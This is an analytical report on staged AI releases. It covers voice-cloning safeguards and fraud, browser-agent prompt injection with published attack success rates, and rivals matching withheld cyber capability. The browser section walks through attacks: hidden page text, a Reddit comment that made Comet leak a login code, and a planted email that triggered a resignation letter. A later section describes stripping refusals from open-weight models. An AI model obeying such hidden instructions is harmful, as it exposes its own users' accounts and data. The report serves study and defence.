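In March 2025 Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, published a comparison of safeguards at six free or low-cost voice-cloning services, chosen to represent a range of practices. It announced the results in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice on each service from publicly available audio. They did so easily on four, according to Brookman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Statement of Justin Brookman* (2025). Those four asked only for a declaration, usually a ticked box, that the customer had the right to use the voice.

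NBC Miami gave the prices and more detail on the other two services.

| Service | Check before cloning, March 2025 | Price of a custom voice | What the researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Customer's declaration | $5 | Easily cloned |
| Speechify | Customer's declaration | Free | Easily cloned |
| PlayHT | Customer's declaration | Free | Easily cloned |
| Lovo | Customer's declaration | Free | Easily cloned |
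| Resemble AI | Recording made live | $1 | A recording played from a computer passed the check |
| Descript | Spoken consent statement | Free | Somewhat effective |

Consumer Reports counted four services with weak safeguards. NBC counted five because it included Resemble AI, which had a check that failed. Resemble AI told NBC that it had "robust safeguards". Descript had the best consent check, but it was one of four services that required only a name, an email address or both to open an account, so it might have had trouble identifying a customer who got past the check.

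According to NBC, the most likely way to get past Descript's check was to clone the voice on another service first. A lax provider can therefore raise the rate of harm from a careful one. This effect is probably limited, since a fraudster who already has a usable clone would make a second one only if the careful service's version sounded much better.

The test supports the claim that a would-be impersonator turned away by OpenAI in 2025 could find an easier tool for $5 or nothing. Consumer Reports picked the six services to show a range, so finding weak checks at four of them doesn't show how common weak checks are across the market. The test also measured whether a stranger could make a clone, not how many customers do so dishonestly. The rivals' harm rate, which the break-even share depends on, was probably well above that of a service with OpenAI's checks, but nobody can calculate the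 ratio from this test.

### What the six services changed afterwards

ElevenLabs responded to the study by listing customer screening, a voice captcha, signed metadata in its audio files, and blocks on the voices of hundreds of public figures, according to Biometric Update's *‘Hi mom, it’s me’*. In 2026 ElevenLabs said its Professional Voice Cloning tool required technological verification. According to a 2026 buying guide from the software firm Fora Soft, professional and instant clones require different kinds of consent. Instant clones are the greater concern, since a scammer's voice only has to be convincing for a few minutes on the phone.

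The block on famous voices has also failed in at least one outside test. ElevenLabs introduced it after the Biden robocall, but 404 Media's *ElevenLabs Block on Cloning Biden's Voice Easily Bypassed* reported that the service would still clone Biden's voice.

By July 2026, Speechify displayed more safeguards, but they hardly worked. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles tested the service for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026). Speechify now asked customers to read a script aloud, but it accepted any words, and customers could skip the script by uploading a file. The students cloned the voices of a public figure and a private person. They then had the service's voices speak the text of known scams, including a grandchild's plea for $5,000 in bail, and had a clone of Biden's voice repeat the robocall's message.

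The Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed this complaint with the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general to prompt an investigation, so it is an advocacy document. It includes the prompts and screenshots, which lets others check the result. Speechify's cloning was free when NBC reported on it, but the Federation found it only on paid plans, which started at $19 a month, billed annually. Requiring payment could deter some abuse because it leaves a record and discourages people who are merely curious, but the fee is small compared with what a successful scam brings in.

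Meta bought PlayHT in July 2025, according to Shibu's (2025) *Meta Acquires AI Startup That Generates Human-Sounding Voices*, and two competitors' websites give 31 December 2025 as the day the service closed. Both competitors were recruiting its customers. Notevibes' *Best Play.ht Alternative in 2026* promised a smooth migration, and Ramesh's *Affected by Play AI / Play HT’s acquisition by Meta?* offered six free months of a service that could also replicate voices. Neither page gives the number of people who switched, so we can't calculate a substitution share from them. They do suggest that the share would be high, because rivals in this market recruit customers who lose their supplier.

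In an April 2026 letter, US Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs, Lovo, Speechify and VEED how they confirm the speaker's consent. ElevenLabs told a reporter that it blocked celebrity voices and used automated and human review, while the other three did not immediately respond, according to Axios' *Senator presses AI voice cloning companies on stopping scammers* (2026).

### Two larger companies enter

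In March 2025, Biometric Update named Microsoft and OpenAI as large companies that had held back voice cloning for fear of misuse. On 25 August 2025, Microsoft released VibeVoice, an open speech model, as a research tool and warned that people could use convincing synthetic speech for impersonation and fraud. The *VibeVoice Technical Report* describes a system that can produce up to 90 minutes of conversation among as many as four speakers.

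Eleven days later Microsoft removed the speech-generation code because it had found people using the tool in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) page did not describe those uses. The page later listed the model's online demo as disabled but still linked to the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Anyone who had copied the code in those eleven days could still run it and repost it.

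By August 2026, Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, listed 85 models that cited the VibeVoice report. This figure does not measure how many copies of the withdrawn software existed, because Microsoft had released other models in the same family, including one that only transcribes speech.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, took a different course around the start of May 2026. According to The Decoder's *xAI's new Custom Voices feature turns a minute of speech*, users could clone their own voices at no extra charge from about a minute of speech. xAI's *Custom Voices* announcement describes checks much like OpenAI's. The speaker reads a passphrase, software transcribes it in real time, and a second program compares the voice with the longer recording. xAI claimed that customers could not clone someone else's voice or use an existing recording.

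That claim seems too strong for part of the product. According to a May 2026 copy of xAI's documentation, enterprise customers can create voices through the API, and the only input listed as required is an audio file. Unless xAI applies its checks elsewhere, the main protection for these accounts would be the contract with the customer. The service was available only in the United States, excluding Illinois.

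xAI, though, offered ordinary users up to 30 voices with a consent check and without requiring them to apply to a sales team. This weakens the case for OpenAI's eligibility rule. If a passphrase and a speaker match work well, OpenAI could offer the same product to everyone at modest risk, and if they don't, an impersonator refused by OpenAI can use xAI. The rule still has some value if xAI's checks are weaker or if OpenAI's cloned voices sound noticeably better, but no published test compares the companies on either point.

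### The Biden robocall and the fraud figures

In the best-known misuse of voice cloning in the United States, a political consultant and a magician used ElevenLabs to make the Biden robocall of January 2024, which urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. OpenAI had by then kept its own model, Voice Engine, private for more than a year, but this did not prevent the call because a rival's product was good enough.

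The response did not depend on OpenAI either. Within days Pindrop, a company that makes fraud-detection tools, announced which speech engine had produced the audio. In February the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices in robocalls count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. The ruling, which NBC called a ban, brought such calls under existing restrictions on artificial and recorded voices, and it gave regulators and state attorneys general a direct route to enforcement, as Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans* points out. The consultant was fined $6 million. These events show that authorities can punish someone within their reach who uses a commercial service, but they offer little evidence that authorities could do the same to a fraudster abroad who runs an open model.

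The harm from voice-cloning fraud is much harder to measure than the harm from one notorious call, because the federal figures also count other scams. The FBI put losses to AI-related scams at $893 million for 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026), but that total covers scams involving any kind of AI. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice* quotes the Federal Trade Commission's figure of nearly $3 billion for impostor scams in 2024, which rose to $3.5 billion in 2025. That figure includes scams by text and email, and calls from people using their own voices.

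Neither number is an upper or lower bound on voice-clone fraud. Victims often can't tell whether a voice was synthetic, and some never report the crime. Family-emergency scams also predate voice cloning, although a Pindrop executive quoted in Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) said their pace and the believability of the voices had changed fundamentally. NBC found little research on how often these scammers use AI.

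Even a precise total of fraud losses wouldn't show what effect OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine had. Losses could have risen after March 2024 and still been lower than if OpenAI had put Voice Engine on general sale. To estimate the difference, researchers would need to know which tools criminals used and what they would have done without them.

### The four steps OpenAI urged

OpenAI hoped the preview would also push society to prepare. It urged banks and others to phase out voice authentication, and called for public education, policies to protect people's voices, and faster work on tracing the origin of audio and video. Some of these efforts had advanced by 2026, but little of that progress can be credited to the preview.

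Before OpenAI raised concerns about banks, Senator Sherrod Brown had questioned the chief executives of six major banks about voice authentication. He did so in May 2023, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Brown, Colleagues Urge CFPB to Protect Consumers from Scams Using AI*. It is unclear whether banks had stopped accepting voices as authentication by 2026. In March 2025, a year after OpenAI's appeal, Pindrop's executive still listed account-takeover scams against call centres among the threats to companies, so the weakness had not disappeared. A warning should have worked best at this step, since a bank can change its login procedure without waiting for a law or for other banks.

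Legal protection has advanced furthest in the states. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects people against strangers who clone their voices for profit, passed shortly before OpenAI's announcement. Public Citizen counted laws against election deepfakes in half the states. The complaint against Speechify relies on newer digital forgery laws in Pennsylvania and Washington.

Federal law has moved more slowly. Consumer Reports petitioned the Federal Trade Commission to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals. Several bills on deepfakes, impersonation and fraud were before Congress in April 2026, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*. Fora Soft described the main American proposal as still advancing in October. OpenAI's private demonstrations from summer 2023 may have influenced some legislators, but the robocall gave them a more obvious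 reason to act.

Public education has a mixed record. The Federal Trade Commission warned consumers about cloned voices in March 2023, a year before OpenAI did. Brookman told the Senate in 2025 that consumer education had advanced significantly but was still not enough. Stories Consumer Reports collected from its members help explain why. A man with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence fell for a call from a supposed nephew. A New York member didn't believe the bank teller who said the call was a scam, because the voice sounded so clearly like her grandson's. An Indiana member told the caller he knew about such scams, then heard what sounded like his grandson and was almost convinced.

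The people who escaped tended to have another way to check. One woman looked at a location app and saw that her daughter was at home. Another noticed that the caller used the wrong name for her. These anecdotes come from people who chose to write in, so they can't show how often warnings succeed. But they suggest that advice to agree on a family password, or to call back on a known number, would help more than advice to listen carefully.

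Tools for tracing audio have improved. ElevenLabs offers a classifier that lets people check whether a clip came from its service, and it has supplied synthetic speech to Reality Defender, a company that trains deepfake detectors. European disclosure rules were in force by October 2026, according to Fora Soft. But a file's metadata does not reach someone who hears the audio over a phone call, and a criminal running an open model has no reason to label his output. Tracing has been more useful for investigating calls, as Pindrop did in New Hampshire, than for stopping them.

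### Would an OpenAI product have added to the misuse?

OpenAI's restraint may have prevented some harm even though any determined fraudster could use a rival's product. Many people who would never search for a specialist cloning service might have tried voice cloning in a product as popular as ChatGPT, and some of them would have misused it.

ElevenLabs' launch supports this. Criminals were already imitating voices with AI in 2019, when the managing director of a British energy company sent $240,000 to Hungary because he thought his boss had told him to. Yet when ElevenLabs opened its beta, users of the message board 4chan quickly posted abusive clips in celebrities' voices, and the company acknowledged "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases", according to Tech Newsday's *ElevenLabs announces safeguards to curb usage of voices for abuse*. The older tools had not met all the demand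 for misuse, and an easier one attracted people who had not bothered before.

By March 2024, however, ElevenLabs and its competitors had already made cloning easy, and OpenAI would have added another easy product. People with no criminal organisation behind them were finding the existing ones. The athletic director of a Maryland high school reportedly used AI to fake a racist rant by his principal after the two had discussed the director's poor performance at work. Brookman noted that a Google search for voice impersonation tools returned several, some of them as paid advertisements. Most of the services in the Consumer Reports test were free, so OpenAI could have done little to widen the market through a lower price.

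The answer also depends on how safe OpenAI's product would have been. If its checks had been no more effective than having users tick a box, withholding it would have prevented the harm from people who would not have gone to a rival and left the rest unchanged. If its checks had made it three times safer than the rivals' products, withholding it would have reduced harm only if more than two thirds of the harm done with it came from such people.

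In early 2024 OpenAI plausibly had a reason to wait. It was saying publicly that a broad release should have a consent check and a list of barred voices, and a hurried launch without them would have added an easy-to-use tool from a famous company during an election year. By October 2026 its approved customers were using a consent check every time they copied a voice, so that reason had largely gone. The remaining restriction probably prevents some pranks and personal vendettas, but it seems unlikely to have much effect on organised fraud. Researchers quoted by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) found that even people with limited technical means could get what they needed to clone voices in real time, which lets a scammer hold a live conversation in someone else's voice.

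Claburn raised a related objection with Grace Gedye, who wrote the Consumer Reports study. She acknowledged that open-source cloning software complicates matters, but thought it was still worthwhile to press American companies to do better. Her reasoning supports consent checks at ElevenLabs and Speechify more strongly than OpenAI's limits on who can buy. A consent check at a widely used service stops some impersonators and requires an honest customer to read aloud for a minute, whereas an eligibility rule turns away honest customers as well.

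The companies hold the data that would show who is right. Hassan asked the four firms how many users they had flagged for breaking their rules, what share they had caught before the service generated a voice without consent, and how many they had caught only afterwards. Comparable figures from OpenAI and xAI would allow an estimate of how much abuse each kind of safeguard lets through, though they would omit undetected attempts.

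## Browser agents, piloted while rivals launched them

OpenAI restricted voice cloning to keep it from people who might use it against others. When Anthropic limited access to its browser agent in August 2025, it mostly excluded the people it was trying to protect, because a hijacked agent usually harms its own user first. Whether the limits helped those people depends on what they used instead and how often anyone attacked browser agents.

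### How a web page can take over an agent

Suppose a user asks a browser agent to summarise a recipe. The page's author has added an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI reading the page to finish with a joke about onions. The user can't see this line, but the agent sends all the page's text to a language model together with the user's request. The model can't reliably tell which words came from the user. If it treats the hidden line as part of the request, it ends the summary with a joke about onions.

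This does no damage because the agent only has to write a sentence. But many agents work in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, a bank and an employer's systems, so the same mistake could send a message or move money. Browsers normally stop code on one site from reading data on another, but that doesn't help here because the agent opens each site as the user and can carry what it reads from one to the next.

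In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib demonstrated an attack on Perplexity's Comet that exposed a user's account to takeover. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building its own agent. They hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment, so an attacker would not need control of the site. When a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the agent, with no further input, looked up the user's email address in their Perplexity account, requested a one-time login code, read the code in the user's Gmail, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. Anyone who saw the reply could then take over the account.

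### A short pilot and a long beta

Brave published this on 20 August 2025. Six days later Anthropic opened its pilot of Claude for Chrome (now Claude in Chrome) to 1,000 subscribers on its Max plan, which cost $100 or $200 a month. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* reported results from 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. On a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that people can't see, the defences cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero.

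Anthropic ran these tests in an experimental mode in which the agent acted with fewer interruptions. In the ordinary mode, the agent asked before publishing, buying or sharing personal data, so a user who read those requests carefully probably faced less risk than in the tests. Anthropic also blocked the agent from financial, adult and pirated-content sites.

The 11.2% rate was already lower than the rate for Anthropic's existing computer-use capability, which let Claude work from a view of the user's screen. Anthropic was limiting a product that, by its own measure, resisted attacks better than one it already offered. It also expected other companies to build browser agents on Claude through its programming interface. The restraint applied to one extension, and a competent programmer could have built something similar with the same model.

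The tightest limits were also brief. Anthropic admitted the remaining Max subscribers on its waitlist on 29 September, according to its release notes, and subscribers on cheaper plans on 18 December. For the next eight months or so, the extension was in beta, and anyone with a paid plan could install it. In the "year of limited release" before general availability in August 2026, Anthropic therefore kept some Max subscribers waiting for about five weeks and other paying customers for less than four months.

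### What the rivals offered

Perplexity limited access to Comet until October, and PPC Land reported the company's claim that millions of people had joined the waitlist by then. Comet became available on Android phones on 20 November, according to Bloomberg Government.

OpenAI already sold an agent that worked in a browser on OpenAI's own computers. On 21 October it put the agent inside a browser on the customer's machine (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, 2025). Some Chrome users already had Google's Gemini assistant when the Claude pilot began, and Google offered it more widely in September. But Gemini in Chrome could not carry out long chores, such as comparing hotels and filling in forms, until Google added "auto browse" (Google, *The new era of browsing*). That feature launched on 28 January 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Google lets the browser take control with major updates to Gemini*, 2026),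 six weeks after Anthropic had opened its extension to every paid plan.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 AI agents, found that once a user started a task, Comet carried it out without approval steps. The table compares Comet with the others.

| Agent | Launch | Who could use it | Limits on what the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Comet | 9 July 2025 | $200-a-month subscribers and some of the waitlist; everyone from 2 October | No approval steps during a task |
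| Claude in Chrome | 26 August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers; all paid plans from 18 December | Asks before high-risk actions; some kinds of site blocked |
| Agent mode in ChatGPT Atlas | 21 October 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, on Apple computers, in preview | Can't download files or run code in the browser; pauses on sensitive sites such as banks |
| Auto browse in Chrome | 28 January 2026 | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers in the United States, in preview | Asks before purchases and social media posts |

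OpenAI and Google also began with previews for paying customers. Their terms differed from Anthropic's mainly in how many people could join on the first day.

Open-source agents had no waiting list. Brave examined one, Nanobrowser, in the research that led it to Comet's weakness, so Nanobrowser was available before the Claude pilot. Another, Browser Use, did not let users step in during a task, and its makers advertised that it could get past websites' bot defences. These programs do the clicking and typing, and usually rely on a large company's model to decide what to do. An open-source agent is harder to withdraw than a commercial one, but its resistance to prompt injection depends partly on a model that a company like Anthropic or OpenAI can improve.

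### What the test results show

Anthropic published three sets of results between the pilot and general release. The August 2025 set used the 123 fixed cases. In November 2025, Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. By August 2026, it was using stronger attacks supplied by professional testers. The percentages below are the share of attacks that succeeded.

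| Test | Model | No added safeguards | Pilot safeguards | November 2025 safeguards | August 2026 safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Claude | 23.6% | 11.2% | | |
| November 2025 | Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% | |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% | |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | | 16.7% | |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | | | 0% |
| August 2026 | Fable 5 | | | | 0.3% |

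Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also scored zero with the August 2026 safeguards.

The table's drop from 11.2% to zero is not a reliable measure of the year's progress, because the test conditions changed. In the two rows for Opus 4.5, the same model with the same November 2025 safeguards gave way to 1.4% of attacks in one test and 16.7% in the other. Between the two tests, Anthropic changed the attacks, switched on the model's extended reasoning, and replaced the system that judged whether an attack had worked.

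The November 2025 and August 2026 rates are also harder to compare because their denominators include only attacks that reached the model. An agent sometimes works through a task without encountering the malicious text. Anthropic noted that this happened more often with Opus 4.5, so 17.6% somewhat overstates the risk to its users relative to users of newer models.

Comparisons within a single test are more reliable. In the November 2025 test, attacks on Sonnet 4 succeeded 10.7% of the time with the pilot's safeguards and 2.0% of the time with the new ones. The model was the same, so Anthropic had improved its safeguards in three months, at least against its own attacker. In the 2026 test, most of the gain came from the model. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 3.8% of the time without added safeguards, far less often than attacks on Opus 4.5 with the best protection available in November.

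Anthropic opened the extension to all paid plans in December, after publishing failure rates of 1.4% to 2.4%, depending on the model. Against the attacks Anthropic later used, the strongest version of that product failed 16.7% of the time, so the earlier rates were a poor guide to the later result. Anthropic had not presented them as a guarantee. It had warned in November that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk and that "no browser agent is immune".

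Anthropic chose the attacks, ran all three tests and decided when to publish. It also trains new models on attacks that have succeeded before, so an old test can become easy while unfamiliar attacks remain hard to resist. The attacks in one test from the pilot never succeeded against three new models, even without added safeguards, so Anthropic retired the test. In the company's favour, it published the 16.7% figure, which was unflattering to a product it had been selling.

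A result of zero also has to be judged by its sample size. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios, according to Anthropic's own documentation. If each scenario were an independent trial, a true success rate as high as 2.3% would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. Real attackers are more dangerous than a random sample of attacks because they keep changing their methods until something works. If an attacker can place hidden text where a million agents will read it, even a 0.3% success rate means 3,000 of them follow it. Anthropic described the successful attacks on Fable 5 as low in severity.

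Outside testing supports Anthropic's claim to be ahead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that the security company Gray Swan tried very strong attacks on models from several developers. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rates for rivals such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 ran as high as 92%. However, Gray Swan tested only the models, and a browser product adds confirmations, blocked sites and filters that may narrow or widen the gap.

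It is less clear that limiting the pilot produced the improvement. Anthropic says the attacks it trains against come from its automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Only monitoring requires customers, and a wider release would have provided more use to monitor. OpenAI developed its own automated attacker while its browser was already on the market. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI describes one attack it found, in which a planted email made the agent send a resignation letter to the user's boss when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. The small pilot did reduce the number of people exposed while Anthropic fixed the defences.

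### Who was kept out, and what they could use

The people most likely to want the extension in September 2025 were Max subscribers on the waitlist. They had few good substitutes that worked in their own browser, because Comet was rationed too. Anthropic cleared that waitlist three days before Comet became free. Switching to Comet would have been easiest for customers on Anthropic's cheaper plans, who could download it for free 11 weeks before they could use Claude in Chrome. From 21 October, those who also paid for ChatGPT and owned a Mac could use Atlas.

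Few people seem to have used browser agents when the pilot began. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of AI use by people who answer online surveys, collected its main data in July and August 2025. It judged that none of its participants had used a browser agent, and noted that the agents were not yet widely available. Paid survey takers have an obvious use for such an agent, although the price would have put many of them off.

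By spring 2026 the numbers were much larger, but they don't measure the same thing for each product. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) listed 6 million users for Claude's extension and 2.4 million for Comet. The Comet figure covers only paying customers, although the browser had been free for months. The 50 million listed for OpenAI's agents is the number of people paying for ChatGPT, many of whom may never have opened agent mode. Browser Use had 89,100 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, but starring a project is more like bookmarking it than using it.

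These figures aren't enough to calculate a substitution share for autumn 2025, but they make it unlikely that most of the people Anthropic kept out went straight to a rival. In a market that small, someone who was denied a browser agent probably kept browsing by hand and so avoided the danger.

### How many attacks there were

The pilot could prevent harm only if somebody was trying to cause it, and the great majority of published cases are demonstrations. Tom's Hardware reported that Brave and the security company Guardio had each shown weaknesses in Comet. PPC Land described a later attack, CometJacking, in which hidden commands in a link made the assistant send out data from the user's email or calendar. Brave found that Comet could follow instructions hidden in an image when a user asked about a screenshot. Fortune (2025) reported two days after Atlas launched that a user had manipulated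 it through hidden "copy to clipboard" actions on a web page.

None of these demonstrations shows a member of the public losing money or data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that documented security incidents were concentrated in browser agents, but it counted reported vulnerabilities as well as any actual losses. In December 2025, OpenAI still said it aimed to find new attacks before outsiders used them.

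Demonstrations may be almost the only attacks the public sees, because victims can't see the hidden text and have little sign that an agent has forwarded an email. Developers can see more. Anthropic lists real-world monitoring among the sources of its attack library, which suggests that it has found at least some genuine attempts, but it has not published a count.

How many people the pilot protected depends mostly on how common attacks were. Suppose Anthropic had let in another 100,000 people that autumn and one in 1,000 had opened a page containing an attack. At a success rate of 11.2%, about 11 people would have been harmed. If only one in 100,000 had opened such a page, probably no one would have been. Attacks were apparently rare in 2025, so the pilot is more likely to have prevented harm to a handful of people than to thousands.

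### Why rivals improved their defences

Perplexity made its first repair in response to a report from Brave, independently of Anthropic. Brave reported the weakness on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity shipped a fix two days later, a month before Anthropic's pilot. Brave found the fix incomplete the next day. A test on 13 August suggested the weakness was fixed, but after publication Brave discovered it was only partly fixed. Pressure from a named researcher with a publication date produced quick but incomplete results.

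Reporting flaws to developers did not always work. Perplexity reportedly told the researchers who found CometJacking, an attack on its Comet browser, that it saw "no security impact". When Brave published further weaknesses in October, Willison (2025) couldn't tell from its account whether the affected companies had fixed them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* credited Perplexity with research on resisting prompt injection but found no safety evaluation of Comet itself, no outside testing, and no attempt to contain the agent beyond defences against prompt injection.

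OpenAI's safeguards were more extensive, and it attributed them to its own work. It said it had spent thousands of hours testing Atlas against attacks before launch, and it offered a logged-out mode in which the agent can't use the customer's accounts. It warned that its safeguards "will not stop every attack". In December it shipped a stronger model in response to attacks that its automated attacker had found. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks*, a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful attacks. Anthropic had by then published attack success rates twice, so its example had not led its largest competitor to do the same.

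The products grew more alike. In August 2025, Brave had recommended that browsers keep the user's instructions separate from page content, check each proposed action against the request, require the user's consent for sensitive steps and separate agent browsing from ordinary browsing. OpenAI's and Google's agents launched with consent steps, and Anthropic's 2026 release checks each action against the request. But consent steps were an obvious precaution, and ChatGPT's agent had them before Atlas launched. The dates and the companies' own explanations suggest that these similarities came from internal testing and public disclosure. Nothing on record links a rival's defences to the small size of Anthropic's pilot.

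### Would a wider release have protected people?

If Claude's agent was safer than Comet, Anthropic might have kept people off Comet by giving them access instead of turning them away. This argument has some force because Claude asked before risky actions and stayed off banking sites, while Comet, as far as its documentation showed, was not designed to do either. Customers also had little chance of discovering this themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* looked for information on eight safety topics for each of five browser agents and found nothing public for 24 of the 40 entries.

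But a wider release could have drawn people away from rival agents only if they were going to use an agent anyway. In August 2025 few people were, and most of them could not easily get Comet. Some would have preferred an agent built into a browser or office software they already had. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) cited warnings that Google's and Microsoft's ties to their own products would make it hard for an outside tool like Claude to win over businesses. Everyone else who joined because of a launch would have been new to browser agents, and Anthropic would have exposed them to a product that failed 11.2% of the company's own attack tests. The restraint therefore probably passed the break-even test in its first weeks. The case for it was weaker by November, when Comet was free, Atlas was out and the failure rate Anthropic measured had fallen to about 2%. Anthropic lifted most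 of the limits within a month, and that timing seems about right.

The other objection to an early launch is that customers who think of Anthropic as the careful company may connect more accounts and watch the agent less closely. If half as many attacks succeed but users give the agent access to twice as much, they are no safer. Two days before the pilot, Willison wrote that he expected the idea of an agent in a browser extension to be "fatally flawed". He gave Anthropic credit for devoting most of its announcement to the dangers, but those warnings help only users who read them and know how to respond.

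Willison's own experience shows how much supervision a careful user might think necessary. In December 2025 he had Claude in Chrome track down a setting in his website's configuration. He found the experience very positive, but he watched the agent "like a hawk" (Willison, 2025). Few customers will watch that closely for long. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic pilots experimental Claude AI plugin that can take control of Chrome* (2025) pointed out that people learn to click through repeated requests for confirmation, so a safeguard that depends on their attention weakens with use.

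No study has measured whether people take more risks with an agent from a company they trust, and the effect could be small. Any such effect became more important with the general release, because Claude in Chrome now approves most of its own actions by default. A classifier checks them first, and the user is asked only about some costly or irreversible steps, such as purchases. In *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*, Anthropic still advised people to begin with sites they trust, because its measures "cannot eliminate" the risk. A user who approved each action had some chance of catching an attack the model missed. With automatic approval, the user's safety depends more on the classifier and on how closely Anthropic's test attacks resemble real ones.

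## How long rivals take to match a withheld capability

OpenAI's Voice Engine and Anthropic's browser agent had rivals almost from the start, which left little lead time. Anthropic did have a lead with Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced on 7 April 2026 and restricted to selected defenders through Project Glasswing because of its hacking ability. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available on 23 April, 16 days later, and some observers thought it was just as good at hacking. On 9 June, nine weeks after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards.

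Measuring Anthropic's lead from the announcement probably understates it. Amodei said a release was first planned for February, which suggests that Anthropic had some version of Mythos by then.

### Closed rivals and open-weight models

A withheld capability can reach the public through another company's closed service or through an open-weight model. The open-weight route usually takes longer, but it matters more for misuse. The developer of a closed model can monitor how customers use it, ban accounts, improve its classifiers after an attack, and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) points out that a developer permanently loses these options once it releases the weights, because people can copy the model and run it on private machines.

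The main safeguard left is refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can often reverse it. Anthropic's researchers used a technique called abliteration to do this to GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that they weakened the model's refusals and it could still do most of its normal tasks.

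An attacker may not even need to alter the weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which sells a closed competitor, but government testers at AISI also got past an open-weight model's refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of their hacking tasks, they succeeded by asking again.

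The break-even share falls when an open-weight model with no working safeguards is released, because that model has a higher harm rate than an equally capable, well-guarded closed rival. The release also helps defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

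### Whether GPT-5.5 matched Mythos

If GPT-5.5 was as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, Anthropic's lead over its closed rivals was about two weeks, counted from the announcement. The two models performed similarly in AISI's first tests, which include narrow tasks, such as working out what a program does without its source code, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported continued improvement on narrow challenges and significant improvement on multi-step attacks. GPT-5.5 then became the second model to complete one of the ranges, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

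AISI also estimates the length of the longest hacking task a model can complete at least 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both significantly outperformed that trend and scored close to 100% on some tests, so those tests could no longer show which model was better.

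The difference between the two became clearer in May, when AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. This version solved the ranges The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed Cooling Tower before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to settle the dispute by combining about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, fitted a straight line to models' scores since early 2025 and measured how far ahead of the line each new model was. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to its Glasswing partners was about 7 months ahead (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

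A model seven months ahead of a trend isn't necessarily seven months ahead of its nearest rival. If both central estimates are right, a model on the trend line would reach GPT-5.5's level in late July 2026 and Mythos Preview's in early November, which puts Mythos Preview about three and a half months ahead of GPT-5.5. But the intervals overlap, so the true difference could be negligible or much larger.

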